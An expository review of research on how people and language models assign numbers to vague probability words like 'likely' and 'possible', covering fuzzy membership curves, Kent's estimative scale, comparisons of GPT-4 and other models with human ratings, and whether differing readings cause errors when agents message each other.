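# How differently language models read vague and hedged words, and whether it matters when they message each other

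## What vague words mean to people and how the meaning is measured

People often use a vague word where they could give a number. A forecaster calls rain "likely", a nurse reports "a few" new cases, an engineer reports opening a valve "slightly", and a manager marks a request "high priority". Such words give a rough position on a scale, and the reader has to estimate the value. Since at least the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people make these estimates. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, learned to write from human text and use these words too, both when they answer people and when they pass work to one another. Researchers have recently begun to study how the models interpret them.

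Suppose a maintenance program sends this message: "The repair is likely to finish before tonight's backup. A few tables need a slight change. High priority." Two readers receive it, and each may let the backup run only if the repair has at least an 80 percent chance of finishing first. One takes "likely" to mean about 70 percent and postpones the backup, while the other takes it to mean about 90 percent and lets the backup run, and both readings are consistent with the dictionary definition.

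The message contains one word from each of four families. "Likely" is a probability word, a word or phrase that stands for a chance. Intelligence analysts call these "words of estimative probability". "A few" is a quantity word, which stands for an amount. "Slight" is a degree word, which stands for the size of a change or a property, and "high priority" is an urgency word, which ranks how soon or how firmly to act. A hedge is any wording that marks a claim as less than certain, so "I think" is a hedge even though it doesn't stand for a chance. A reading is the number, amount or action that a person or model takes a vague word to mean. The sender writes the message, and the receiver must act on it. Readings of probability words are convenient to measure because every chance, whether of rain or of war, lies on the same scale from 0 to 1.

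### From a single number to a curve

The simplest way to measure what a word like "likely" means to someone is to ask what percentage it stands for. The answers are easy to compare, but they don't show how wide a range of probabilities the word covers. To find that range, a researcher can ask for the lowest and highest probability the word covers. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995), a review of the field, reports that for a single person, "almost certain" and "almost impossible" typically cover about 0.1 of the probability scale, while "possible" covers more than half of it.

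*A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language* (Hersh and Caramazza, 1976) describes the edge of a word's meaning as a region where the word gradually stops applying. A range can't show this, because every probability inside it counts as equally good and everything outside it counts as wrong. The paper uses fuzzy set theory, a branch of mathematics in which a thing can belong to a set to some degree. *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) applies the idea to chances. Its membership function gives each probability from 0 to 1 a value for how well the word fits it, where 0 means the word does not apply at all and 1 means it fits perfectly. The function is not a probability distribution, so the area under its curve need not be 1.

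To draw such a curve, the experimenters showed a person two spinners with different chances of success and asked which one "likely" described better, and by how much. This method is slow because the whole curve requires many pairs. *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987) compared it with a quicker method, in which people rate directly how well a word fits a probability. The two methods gave similar enough results that the same research group relied on the quicker one in several later studies.

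Here are invented membership values of "likely" for the two readers of the backup message.

| Probability | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second reader | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The first curve peaks at 0.7 and the second at 0.9. A weighted average takes in the rest of the curve as well. With μ(p) for the membership value of probability p, it is

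W = Σ p·μ(p) / Σ μ(p),

which comes to 2.16/3.0 = 0.72 for the first reader and 2.56/3.0 = 0.85 for the second. The same weights give a measure of spread, the square root of Σ (p − W)²·μ(p) / Σ μ(p), and here it is about 0.11 and 0.12. Both readers find "likely" a decent description of an 80 percent chance, so in conversation they might never notice that they differ. The backup rule forces each of them down to one number. As Budescu and Wallsten put it, "one can have imprecise opinions, but one cannot take imprecise actions."

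Researchers can test whether the curves capture meaning or only a habit of answering odd questions. In one experiment that Budescu and Wallsten describe, one person saw a spinner and described its chances in words, and a second person, who could not see it, used the words to bid on a gamble. About half the time, the second person's curve for the chosen phrase was higher at the intended probability than their curve for any other phrase in use. Budescu and Wallsten call that remarkable, given how many phrases people used to describe the chances.

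### Fixing numbers to words

The best-known attempt to tie probability words to numbers began with a misunderstanding at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In March 1951 an official estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc "a serious possibility". In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65:35 in favour of an attack, but the planners had understood something far lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed the wording, and their odds in favour of an attack ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

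With a colleague, Maxwell Foster, Kent first chose 11 phrases and attached odds to each. They soon saw that the evidence behind an intelligence estimate could not support such fine distinctions, and they began again from the numbers, with five bands:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 |
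| Probably not | 30% | about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 |

Even Kent did not keep to the table exactly. He lists "unlikely" as a synonym of "probably not", yet in his note to readers he explains it as a chance of about one in four. He also saw that combining hedges implies lower odds than any writer intends. If "we believe" and "likely" each stand for 75 percent, then "we believe it likely" should mean 56 percent, so he proposed to let "likely" alone express the odds. Some colleagues, whom he nicknamed the poets, objected that his definitions gave language a bogus precision and that plenty of readers would not take them in anyway. Kent granted the second point. According to an editorial note to a later edition of his essay, his efforts "did not prevail". Several professions have since adopted their own word scales, however.

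In a companion study, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what the words already meant to them. He counted a word's meaning as agreed if at least 70 percent of the answers were within 10 points of the most common one. "Almost certainly" met this standard, with 99 percent of analysts placing it around 90, as did "likely", with 83 percent placing it around 70. "Possibly" and "serious possibility" did not, and the analysts' answers for "serious possibility" had two separate peaks. There was even less agreement on "few" and "many", and more than a quarter of those asked refused to put a figure on either.

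Mosteller and Youtz (1990) later pooled 20 such studies, covering 52 expressions, in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*. Respondents included students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the average varied only modestly between studies. They also found that "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70, "very likely" means about 85. *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (1986) reports nearly identical medians for 12 expressions among physicians, medical students and other professionals. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz had people translate words into numbers and numbers into words, and the two methods gave closely matching results.

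Researchers compare language models with two more recent collections of human ratings. The first is Fagen-Ulmschneider's 2019 survey of 123 people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the studies whose ratings researchers use to turn a model's words back into numbers. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) provides the second, from 94 people questioned about 14 expressions. Each question gave a named speaker's statement, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked how probable the speaker thought the claim was. Nobody could check the claims, so participants could rely little on their own knowledge. Each participant answered twice for each expression, in steps of five points, which gave 188 answers per expression.

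### Stable averages, unlike readers

Two groups of a hundred people may share an average for "likely" even though the members of each group disagree widely, so a steady average can mislead about how the one reader of a message will understand it. Budescu and Wallsten cite studies of army personnel, psychologists and children aged 9 to 15. In all three, answers varied far more from person to person than when the same person answered on separate occasions. *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms* also found individual differences that were "large but stable". The shape of the curve varies too. For "unlikely", a quarter of the people in one study had a curve that fell steadily from a probability of zero, while for two thirds it rose to a peak and then fell.

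People are less consistent when they choose words than when they interpret them. In another experiment in the same review, 20 people described 11 spinners six times each and used 111 different phrases. In roughly half of the cases, one person's use of a phrase varied more than its use varied between people. Receivers also tended to place a phrase closer to 50 percent than its sender had meant it, so strong claims came across as weaker than intended. Budescu and Wallsten call it an "illusion of communication" when both sides believe they have understood each other despite such differences.

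"Possible" is the extreme case because, as Kent had already seen, it has two established senses. In one, it covers everything between impossible and certain and implies no particular odds. In the other, it comes last in the series "certain, probable, possible" and means a low chance, somewhere under 40, 30 or 20 percent. Wark recorded a range as its midpoint, which added to the confusion, because an analyst who took "possible" to mean anything from 10 to 90 percent was entered as 50, the same as colleagues who meant an even chance. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that the human answers split between a group near zero and a group near 50 percent, with a mean of about 37 percent that represents few people in either group. Ulmer and colleagues give an average of 42 percent and probabilities from 17 to 89 percent.

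### What shifts a reading

People read the same word differently depending on the event it describes. The best-documented influence is the base rate, or how common such events are. People take "probable" snow in the mountains of North Carolina to mean a higher chance in December than in October. Budescu and Wallsten report that the average shift in this line of work exceeded 11 percentage points across nine probability words, with larger shifts for words such as "likely" and "possible" than for "improbable".

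Training only partly stops people from reading the same word differently in different contexts. US weather forecasters may use "chance" in rain forecasts only for probabilities of 30 to 50 percent. But when researchers asked them about medicine, they read "chance" as 39 percent for a twisted ankle being sprained and not broken, and as 18 percent for life-threatening effects of a flu shot. Budescu and Wallsten infer that nobody can set the meanings of such words by rule. However, the questions were outside the forecasters' field, so the result shows that a definition doesn't carry over well to other fields, but not how well forecasters keep to it when the subject is weather.

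The severity of an outcome also affects how people read vague words. Ulmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged "possible" deafness more likely than "possible" insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. Their explanation is that speakers soften bad news and listeners allow for the softening. The evidence for severity is less consistent than the evidence for base rates. Severe illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, so in medical examples severity tends to raise readings while the lower base rate tends to reduce them. One study found lower readings for more severe outcomes, and in another, cancer patients responded similarly whether the side effect was illness or death.

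How people use a vague word also depends on which other words are available. Persaud, McMahan and colleagues, in *When is Likely Unlikely*, had 360 people describe spinners and colour patches with words from a fixed list, or with "none of the above". Adding "very likely" to the list changed the range of probabilities that people called "likely". Changing the list hardly affected how people used colour words. When "orange" was missing, many people chose "none of the above" for an orange patch rather than call it red or yellow. They almost never chose that option for probabilities, and instead used the available words more broadly.

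In a survey of 442 students that Budescu and Wallsten summarise, 65 percent preferred to express uncertainty in words, but 70 percent preferred to receive it in numbers. Speakers have a reason to prefer words, since a bare "70 percent" can suggest more knowledge than they have. Listeners also usually take a round figure such as 65 percent as an approximation, so numbers are not perfectly precise either.

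### Putting the question to a model

Researchers question a language model much as they question a person, using a prompt, the text that the model receives. Petridis and colleagues gave each model one word at a time and asked for the probability that the event it described would happen. The model had to answer with a single whole number, on a scale where 0 meant "definitely not", 50 meant a coin flip and 100 meant "definitely". The researchers stated the direction of the scale because some models had reversed it in trial runs. A second version also asked for a short explanation. Belem and colleagues instead kept the setup of their human study, in which a speaker believes that something is likely. Presenting a word alone measures its general meaning. With a speaker, the model has to judge what somebody else has in mind, and its own opinion of the claim can affect the answer.

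A model may answer the same prompt differently each time. It generates text piece by piece, computing a probability for each possible next piece, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. Belem and colleagues mainly used temperature 0, which makes models easy to compare but hides how probable each answer was, and they checked their results at temperature 1. Petridis and colleagues asked about each word ten times at each provider's default temperature, which is what an ordinary user would get. Defaults differ between providers, so if one model's answers vary more than another's, temperature may be part of the reason.

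Ten answers from one model are more like one person's answers on ten occasions than answers from ten people, though even that comparison is loose. They also don't amount to a membership function. If a model gives 70 seven times and 80 three times, "likely" may fit both numbers well for that model, or the answers may simply be noisy, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

Another test needs no human answers. Petridis and colleagues gave a model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and in a separate query asked the model what number that word stood for. The round-trip error is the difference between the first number and the last. If the starting numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that ignores its input and always answers 50 will be off by 25 points on average. A model that gives only k different answers will be off by at least 25/k points on average, or 2.5 points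 with ten answers. It reaches that minimum when each answer covers a stretch of the scale 100/k wide and sits in the middle of it, since the average distance from the middle is a quarter of the width.

### Order, value and cut-off

A few measures can be used to compare two readers, or a model with people. The difference of medians is the gap between the two sides' middle answers for one word. It shows which side reads the word higher, and a single stray reply, such as one from a model that flipped the scale, barely affects it. Mean absolute error averages the size of the gaps over many words or trials and ignores their direction, so a reading 10 points too high does not cancel one 10 points too low.

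Both measures usually reduce people's answers to a single number, even though those answers vary widely. A reader who answers 50 for "possible" misses the mean of 37 by 13 points but still agrees with one of the two large groups of people. Belem and colleagues therefore use proportional agreement, which scores an answer by the share of people who gave that same answer. If 30 percent of people say 70 for "likely", a model's answer of 70 scores 0.30. The highest possible score is the share of people who gave the most common answer, which is low for a word that people disagree about. Proportional agreement also has a flaw, because it penalizes any departure from the most common answer, including one that the context would justify.

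None of these figures settles whether two readers will do the same thing. Take two imaginary models with these medians, in percent:

| | "unlikely" | "possible" | "likely" | "very likely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 | 40 | 70 | 85 |
| Model B | 25 | 50 | 80 | 90 |

Both models rank the four words in the same order, but the values they assign differ by a mean absolute gap of 8.75 points. Whether this gap changes what a receiver does depends on the cut-off, the level at which the receiver switches from one action to another. Under the backup rule, which has a cut-off of 80 percent, Model B runs the backup on "likely" and Model A does not. With a cut-off of 60 percent, the two would act alike on all four words, though the gap would be the same. Two receivers with identical readings can also act differently if their cut-offs differ. If both read "likely" as 75 percent, a receiver with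 a cut-off of 70 percent acts and one with a cut-off of 80 percent waits.

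## Three answers to whether the differences matter

Developers increasingly build systems from several agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in steps and can run other software. One agent may plan the work while another does it. Engineers call it a handoff when one agent passes a result or a task to another. The agents may run on models from different companies, and they often write to each other in ordinary language, including vague words. An agent that reads "likely" in a message may act on its own reading of the word instead of asking what the sender meant, as a person could ask a colleague.

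Research on vague and hedged words suggests three answers to whether different readings do any harm. The first is that models learned the words from much the same human writing, so hedged messages are understood well enough. The second is that the remaining differences follow a pattern and depend on which model reads the message, so they can reverse a decision. The third is that the word itself is seldom the main problem, because the sender's doubt is missing from the message or the receiver's own beliefs override it. This grouping is editorial rather than the researchers' own, and some of their work supports more than one answer.

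### Models learned the words from similar text

A model learns how people use words mostly in pretraining, when its developer trains it to predict text from a vast collection of human writing. The argument depends on different developers' collections overlapping a good deal. People who write "very likely" usually mean a higher chance than people who write "likely", so any model that predicts their writing well should learn that order, whichever developer trained it.

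Petridis and colleagues conclude that models inherit the "structure" of human readings but not fully their calibration. The structure is the order of the words and fixed points such as "impossible" and "even chance". Calibration here means that a model's numbers match people's. The researchers attribute the structure to the pretraining text because nearly all the models they tested had it, whatever their size or maker. The models also disagree with one another most about "possible", which also divides people, and it is hard to see why a developer would have taught them that on purpose.

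Belem and colleagues give another reason to doubt that models acquired the ability in later training. The public datasets that developers use to teach models to follow instructions contain no tasks framed like the ones in their study. They say it's unclear how models acquired the ability, but the absence of such tasks makes pretraining text a more plausible source.

Petridis and colleagues write about people and models, and don't go so far as to claim that hedged messages work well between agents. *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* (Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that communication succeeds to the extent that the listener understands what the speaker means. By that standard, a rough understanding is often enough, because a small difference between two readings matters only when a cut-off falls between them. People also work together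 despite reading the same words differently, so models that agree about as well as people do should be able to do the same.

Hedged words may even be read more accurately between two models than between a model and a person. Petridis and colleagues find that models tend to assign these words higher probabilities than people do, so a person will usually take a model's "unlikely" to mean a lower chance than the model does. That person would be too reassured by "side effects are unlikely" and too pessimistic about "recovery is unlikely". This error would disappear between two models with the same upward shift, but the size of the shift varies between models, so the error would usually cancel only in part.

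The weak point of this answer is that two receivers can rank words in the same order and still act differently, as the imaginary Models A and B do.

### The reading depends on the receiver

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared several models with people and with each other. The GPT models they tested matched people on phrases such as "almost certain" and "about even", which leave little room for interpretation, but differed from them on most others. A sender with moderate doubt needs the words in between, such as "likely" and "unlikely".

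The differences matter because they are systematic. A receiver that always reads "likely" ten percentage points too high can repeatedly take the same wrong action, whereas random errors would partly cancel over many messages.

In *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an article about this research, Ballon imagines how a decision could change. A doctor notes that serious side effects of a vaccine are "unlikely", meaning a 1 or 2 percent chance. An AI assistant turns her notes into an email that warns of "a meaningful risk". She sends it unchanged, and the patient considers putting off the vaccination. The assistant first receives a message and then writes one, as an agent in the middle of a chain would.

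*We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) suggests a cause. People may interpret such words from context and personal experience, whereas models "may be averaging over conflicting usages" in their training data. Suppose half the writers in one model's training text use "likely" to mean a chance of about 60 percent, and the other half mean about 80. The average is 70, which none of them meant. If three quarters of the writers in another developer's text mean 80 and the rest mean 60, the average is 75. Pretraining could therefore lead two models to rank the words in the same order but assign them different percentages.

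One comparison by Tang and colleagues fits this idea. ERNIE-4, a model that the Chinese company Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text, differed from GPT-3.5 on several expressions even when both received the same Chinese prompts. The researchers argue that the differences aren't simply due to GPT-3.5 not understanding Chinese. But the two models differ in more than their training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

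Averaging also can't explain everything, because a model that averaged over what people mean by "likely" should end up near the human average, and models tend to end up above it. A model that averages could still end up above it if people use the word differently in writing than in surveys, for instance if they write "likely" out of politeness when they are nearly sure. Kejriwal offers averaging only as a possible explanation.

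Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, apply the argument directly to messages between models. They divide communication into steps:

z* → m → Z → A

The sender has a task z* in mind and writes a message m. The receiver infers from m which task Z to do, then takes an action A. If Z differs from z*, that is an interpretation failure. If the receiver understood the task but did it badly, that is a capability failure, and better wording may not help.

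Their example is a hospital system in which one agent tells another to "prioritise urgent cases". One receiver might rank patients by how severe their symptoms are and another by how soon they need treatment. Both are reasonable readings of "urgent", and both receivers may be good at the job they think they have been given. Yang and colleagues define the risk of such a failure as

P(Z is not the intended task | m, z*, x, R),

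where x is the information available to the sender and R is the receiver. Because R is part of the definition, the same message can be safe with one receiver and risky with another. A receiver here means a model together with its set-up, including its standing instructions, tools and memory.

Even large differences between receivers don't always give the sender a reason to find out which one it has. Suppose one wording fails in 10 percent of cases with receiver 1 and 30 percent with receiver 2, while another fails in 5 and 20 percent. Receiver 2 fails much more often with both, but the second wording is better for either receiver, so the sender should always use it. Now suppose the second wording instead fails in 20 percent of cases with receiver 1 and 5 percent with receiver 2. If both receivers are equally common and the sender doesn't know which it has, the second wording is the better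 choice and fails 12.5 percent of the time on average. A sender that knows can choose the better wording for each receiver and lower the average to 7.5 percent. Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, knowing the receiver helps only if it can change which message is best. They also concede that most of the improvement in their experiments came from rewording that helped every receiver.

Their interpretation failures concern which task the receiver thinks it should do. A ten-point difference in how models read "likely" counts only if it changes the task, so their work supports the claim that readings depend on the receiver more directly than it supports the claim that probability words cause the damage.

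### The doubt is lost before or after the word

A receiver can misread a hedge only if the message contains one. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that agents often pass on decisions without the doubt behind them. Many handoffs have a fixed format, such as a search query, a command to another program or a form. Suppose an agent has to choose which of two databases to search. It may be almost sure of its choice or nearly undecided, but it sends the same query to the same database either way, so the next agent can't tell how sure it was.

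Shi and colleagues call the result "confidence laundering". One agent passes on an uncertain decision in a tidy form, and the next agent trusts it more than it should, because a complete command looks ready to run and a filled-in field looks as if somebody has checked it. Later agents build on the decision, so a small doubt at the start can become a large error. A later agent may still notice that the evidence is weak, but it has to estimate the risk again from the finished output, without knowing which alternatives the first agent nearly chose.

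This is partly an argument for more hedges, since a query with the note "probably the right database" would be better than the query alone. But Shi and colleagues argue that even a confidence score isn't enough, because it can show that a result is risky without showing why. A bare "probably" has the same limitation. The next agent should try another tool if the first one doubted its choice of tool, but ask for clarification if the request was unclear. Shi and colleagues also point out that an explanation in words depends on its phrasing and may not reflect how uncertain the model was.

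The model receiving a message can also lose the doubt in it. Belem and colleagues say a model that mixes its own view of a claim with the speaker's is failing at "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what somebody else believes. In their opening example, two passages with the same structure report that scientists believe a claim "probable". The first claim is that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and the second is that early vaccination raises the chance of autism. In its headlines, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" the first claim is true, but that a study "suggests" a "possible" link for the second. This is prior-knowledge bias, a shift in the reader's estimate of a speaker's certainty caused by the reader's own beliefs.

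Belem and colleagues worry that the outcome then depends more on what the model learned in training, which may be wrong or out of date, than on the text it is given. In a handoff, this would do the most damage when the sender has new evidence for a surprising claim, because the receiver is then most likely to discount the claim.

But a receiver is sometimes right to use its own knowledge. A reader who knows that vaccines don't cause autism shouldn't start to think they probably do because of one message. The bias is clearly an error when the receiver has to report what the sender believed or pass it on to a third agent. When the receiver has to decide what to do, it should consider both the message and its own knowledge, but it is hard to know how much weight to give each.

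Using the same model throughout wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, warns against assuming that agents which share a model must understand one another, because each interprets a message from its own context. For a language model, context includes its instructions and the earlier messages it has seen. A copy that has spent the day on routine maintenance may well read "urgent" differently from one that has been handling a security breach. Burgess works from Promise Theory, a framework for describing how independent agents cooperate, in which the receiver ultimately decides what a message leads to. An agent in the middle of a chain can also distort a message unintentionally.

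Two agents understand each other perfectly only if translating from one agent's language to the other's and back leaves every meaning unchanged. Burgess thinks this is unlikely without strict prior agreement. This test is harder than the round trip that Petridis and colleagues used, where a single model only had to agree with itself. But Burgess's argument is theoretical and doesn't show how often two copies of a model misunderstand each other in practice.

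### What each answer predicts

All three answers could be partly right, because a system can lose some of the sender's doubt at the handoff and misread the rest. They differ over which fault does the most damage. Their predictions for words of amount, degree and urgency are largely extrapolations, because most of the arguments above concern probability words or whole messages.

| Disputed question | Similar text is enough | The receiver matters most | The doubt is lost elsewhere |
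|---|---|---|---|
| Do models give probability words the same numbers? | Same order, small gaps | Same order, but lasting gaps between models | Gaps exist but rarely decide the outcome |
| Does context outweigh the word? | The word largely fixes the reading | Context moves some models more than others | Context and prior belief often outweigh the word |
| Do models agree on words for amounts? | About as well as people do | Each model has its own pattern | It depends mainly on what is being counted |
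| Do words for degree and urgency lead to the same action? | Usually | Not when receivers have different cut-offs | The situation affects the action more than the word does |
| Does the message carry the sender's doubt? | Well enough, through hedges | Often, but receivers read it differently | Often not |
| Do agents misread each other's messages? | Rarely | Much more with some receivers than others | Yes, even when they share a model |
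| What reduces the damage? | Little is needed | Numbers, agreed definitions or wording that suits the receiver | Passing on the doubt and the reason for it |

An experiment could test these three answers by giving the same tasks and instructions to pairs of agents that share a model and to pairs that combine models from different developers. If similar training text is enough for models to understand each other's hedges, both kinds of pair should do well. If differences between models cause most of the trouble, the mixed pairs should fail more often. If the doubt usually disappears before the sender chooses its words, pairs that share a model should fail about as often as mixed pairs, even if their agents take "likely" to mean the same number.

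## Do models give probability words the same numbers

A few years ago, language models could barely tell probability words apart. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) gave models a short description, such as a man in a white shirt taking a picture, and two versions of a conclusion: "It is certain that a man takes a picture" and "It is unlikely that a man takes a picture". People had already rated how probable the conclusion was. The correct version used a word that matched their rating, and the wrong version used a word for a probability at least 40 percentage points away from it. A model passed if it gave the correct version the higher score.

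GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, passed 45.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. RoBERTa, another small model, passed 53.2 percent of the time, while two researchers who took the same test scored 89.5 percent. After further training on examples of the task, RoBERTa reached 84.4 percent. Models of this size had therefore learned little about probability words from ordinary text, although they were able to learn them. These results aren't directly comparable with later ones because the models only scored sentences and weren't asked for a number.

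### GPT-4 against people

Later models follow instructions, so researchers can ask them for a number. Tang and colleagues put each of the 17 phrases in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey into 15 short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us". They then asked the model for the probability that "they will launch before us". This gave 15 answers for each phrase to compare with the answers of the 123 people in the survey.

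In the 2024 preprint, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the 17 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. Ballon, writing about the version later published in *npj Complexity*, gives 13 of 17 without saying which model he means. GPT-4's median was 15 points from people's for "likely" and 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance". The medians were identical for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". Although GPT-4 is the more capable model, GPT-3.5 was generally closer to people, with a gap of only 5 points on "probable". These figures are for English sentences without "he" or "she" as the subject, and using another language or a gendered subject changed some of the answers.

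The count of 12 phrases makes the disagreement look worse than it is. A significance test shows that a difference probably exists, not how large it is, so a 5-point difference counts as much as a 15-point one. One person rating the same 15 sentences would probably also differ significantly from the crowd on many phrases, because readings vary a lot between people but each person's stay fairly stable over time. The tasks also differed slightly. The people put numbers on phrases, while the models judged events in sentences, so what a model has learned about film festivals or crowded museums could affect its answer. Tang and colleagues add that their human figures come from undergraduates, who may not represent people in general.

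Kejriwal's *Fortune* article about this research ran under a headline claiming that chatbots "mean 80% when they say 'likely' but humans hear 65%". In the article, he writes only that a model "might" use the word that way, and the two figures are an illustration. The 15-point gap between them matches the one his team measured for GPT-4, but the headline is about chatbots in general.

GPT-4 looks much more human in the study by Maloney and colleagues. They told people and GPT-4 that a doctor or financial adviser had chosen a phrase to convey a certain chance, and asked them to guess that chance for each of 23 phrases. They then treated each reader's 23 guesses as a point in space and added up its distances to everyone else's points. GPT-4's total was below the median person's for both medical and investment advice, so it agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another.

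GPT-4 still differed from people in a regular way. The line that best predicts the median human reading from GPT-4's reading is

human = 1.6 + 0.83 × GPT-4

for investment advice, and

human = 11.4 + 0.83 × GPT-4

for medical advice. Where GPT-4 answered 80 percent, the median person would therefore be at about 68 percent for investments and 77 percent for medicine. Where it answered 20 percent, the median person would be at about 18 and 28 percent. GPT-4 spread the phrases further apart than people did, and in medicine it read the weak ones lower than people did. Maloney and colleagues used a single run of the model, and random error in that run would also flatten the line, so the true difference may be smaller. They also left one phrase out of each analysis, "low risk" for investments and "not certain" for medicine, because GPT-4 and people were so far apart on it.

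These two studies are compatible, since GPT-4 can differ from the human average and still fall well within the range of individual people. GPT-4 is good enough if the standard is the misunderstanding people already tolerate from one another. But the human range is wide, so two models could both fall within it and still give the same word very different numbers.

### Nineteen models and eleven words

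In the broadest comparison so far, Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models on 11 expressions. Eight of these form four pairs of opposites, such as "unlikely" and "likely", and the other three are "possible", "even chance" and "almost certain". The researchers compared each model's ten answers per expression with Mosteller and Youtz's human averages. The models came from six developers, but 11 of the 19 were OpenAI's, so an average over all of them mostly describes OpenAI's models.

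The models ranked the words in the same order as people did. They also agreed almost perfectly with people and with one another on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51 percent on average and people at about 37 percent. People divide into two groups on this word, and the models' average is close to one of them.

Petridis and colleagues don't give a single figure for how far above people the models read most of the other words, but it's possible to work one out from their comparison of opposites. For a word w and its opposite w̄, they define

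D(w, w̄) = μ(w) + μ(w̄) − 100,

where μ is the average reading in percent. If "unlikely" means 20 and "likely" means 80, D is zero. If "unlikely" means 20 and "likely" means 65, D is −15. Subtracting the human D from the models' D gives the combined upward shift of the two words, and half of that is the average shift per word, which the last column shows.

| Pair | D, models | D, people | Average shift per word |
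|---|---|---|---|
| impossible / certain | −0.07 | −2 | 1.0 |
| very unlikely / very likely | −4.26 | −7 | 1.4 |
| improbable / probable | −8.75 | −16 | 3.6 |
| unlikely / likely | −4.29 | −15 | 5.4 |

For "likely" and "unlikely" together, the average model was about 5 points above people, a third of the gap that Tang and colleagues found between people and GPT-4 on "likely" alone. The models' numbers for opposite words also came closer to adding up to 100 than people's did. This doesn't necessarily mean that models are more logical, because the human sums were below 100 and any upward shift would bring them closer. The models also varied a good deal. For "unlikely" and "likely", D had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across models, so the two numbers added up to more than 100 for some models and about 90 for others.

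In Petridis and colleagues' tests, models read both negative and positive words higher than people did, and both shifts were clearly significant. The shift for negative words was larger by about 2.1 points on average and 0.9 at the median. This difference was at the usual threshold of significance in one test (p = 0.05) and just outside it in another (p = 0.067). It wasn't significant when the models also had to explain their answers, though with only 19 models the tests could easily have missed a small effect. The abstract describes models as "diverging systematically at the negative end", which suggests a particular problem with words such as "unlikely". That is a stronger claim than the tests support, and the paper itself calls the asymmetry "suggestive rather than established".

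When asked to explain their answers, most models became more consistent from one try to the next, but the models' answers moved further apart from one another. The upward shift remained, and for two of the smaller models, Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B, the gap between their answers and people's seems to have grown for "possible" and "probable". Some explanations showed that a model had misunderstood the question. GPT-5.4 nano, a small and cheap version of GPT-5.4, sometimes put "impossible" near zero, sometimes at 50 percent, citing a lack of context, and once at 90 percent. GPT-OSS 20B once estimated how often anybody would type that exact prompt, and so gave "almost certain" a 1 percent chance.

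For "possible", several large models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave less consistent numbers when they had to explain themselves. They may have switched between the word's two established senses, although Petridis and colleagues didn't test whether the answers formed two groups. Any effect of the explanations is also hard to interpret because the prompt asked for a "number" and then a "reason". If a model followed that order and did no hidden reasoning first, it chose its number before explaining it, so the longer instructions would have changed the answers, not the act of explaining.

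The study has other limits. Petridis and colleagues used one fixed wording for their instructions, so some of the upward shift may come from that wording. The models also ran at different default temperatures. The human benchmark dates from 1990, and people may use the words differently now. This seems the least serious limit, because Tang and colleagues say that Fagen-Ulmschneider's much newer survey found readings largely consistent with Kent's. The newest model in the study is GPT-5.5, and developers have released others since.

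### From a number to a word and back

An agent that exchanges messages has to choose probability words as well as interpret them. Tang and colleagues tested how GPT-4 chooses them by giving it raw data and a short list of phrases. In one question, the model saw the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and had to pick a phrase for the chance that the next one would be below 99: "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not". GPT-4 did better than random guessing on all four of the study's measures of consistency, but fell well short of a perfect score on most of them.

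GPT-4 got a nearly perfect score on a measure of whether a model's phrases stay in the right order as the confidence levels in the questions increase. This was mainly because it kept choosing the same phrase, which never breaks the order. Its score dropped steeply on a stricter version that doesn't accept a constant answer. Asking the model to reason step by step improved only one of the four measures.

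The round-trip test of Petridis and colleagues also has to allow for models that keep giving the same answer. They drew 30 whole numbers at random between 0 and 100, 26 of them distinct, and had each model convert each draw to a word and back five times, for a total of 150 trips per model. If the starting and recovered numbers were unrelated and both spread evenly over the scale, they would differ by 33.3 points on average. A model that always answers 50 would have an average error of only 25, so Petridis and colleagues used 25 as the average error to beat.

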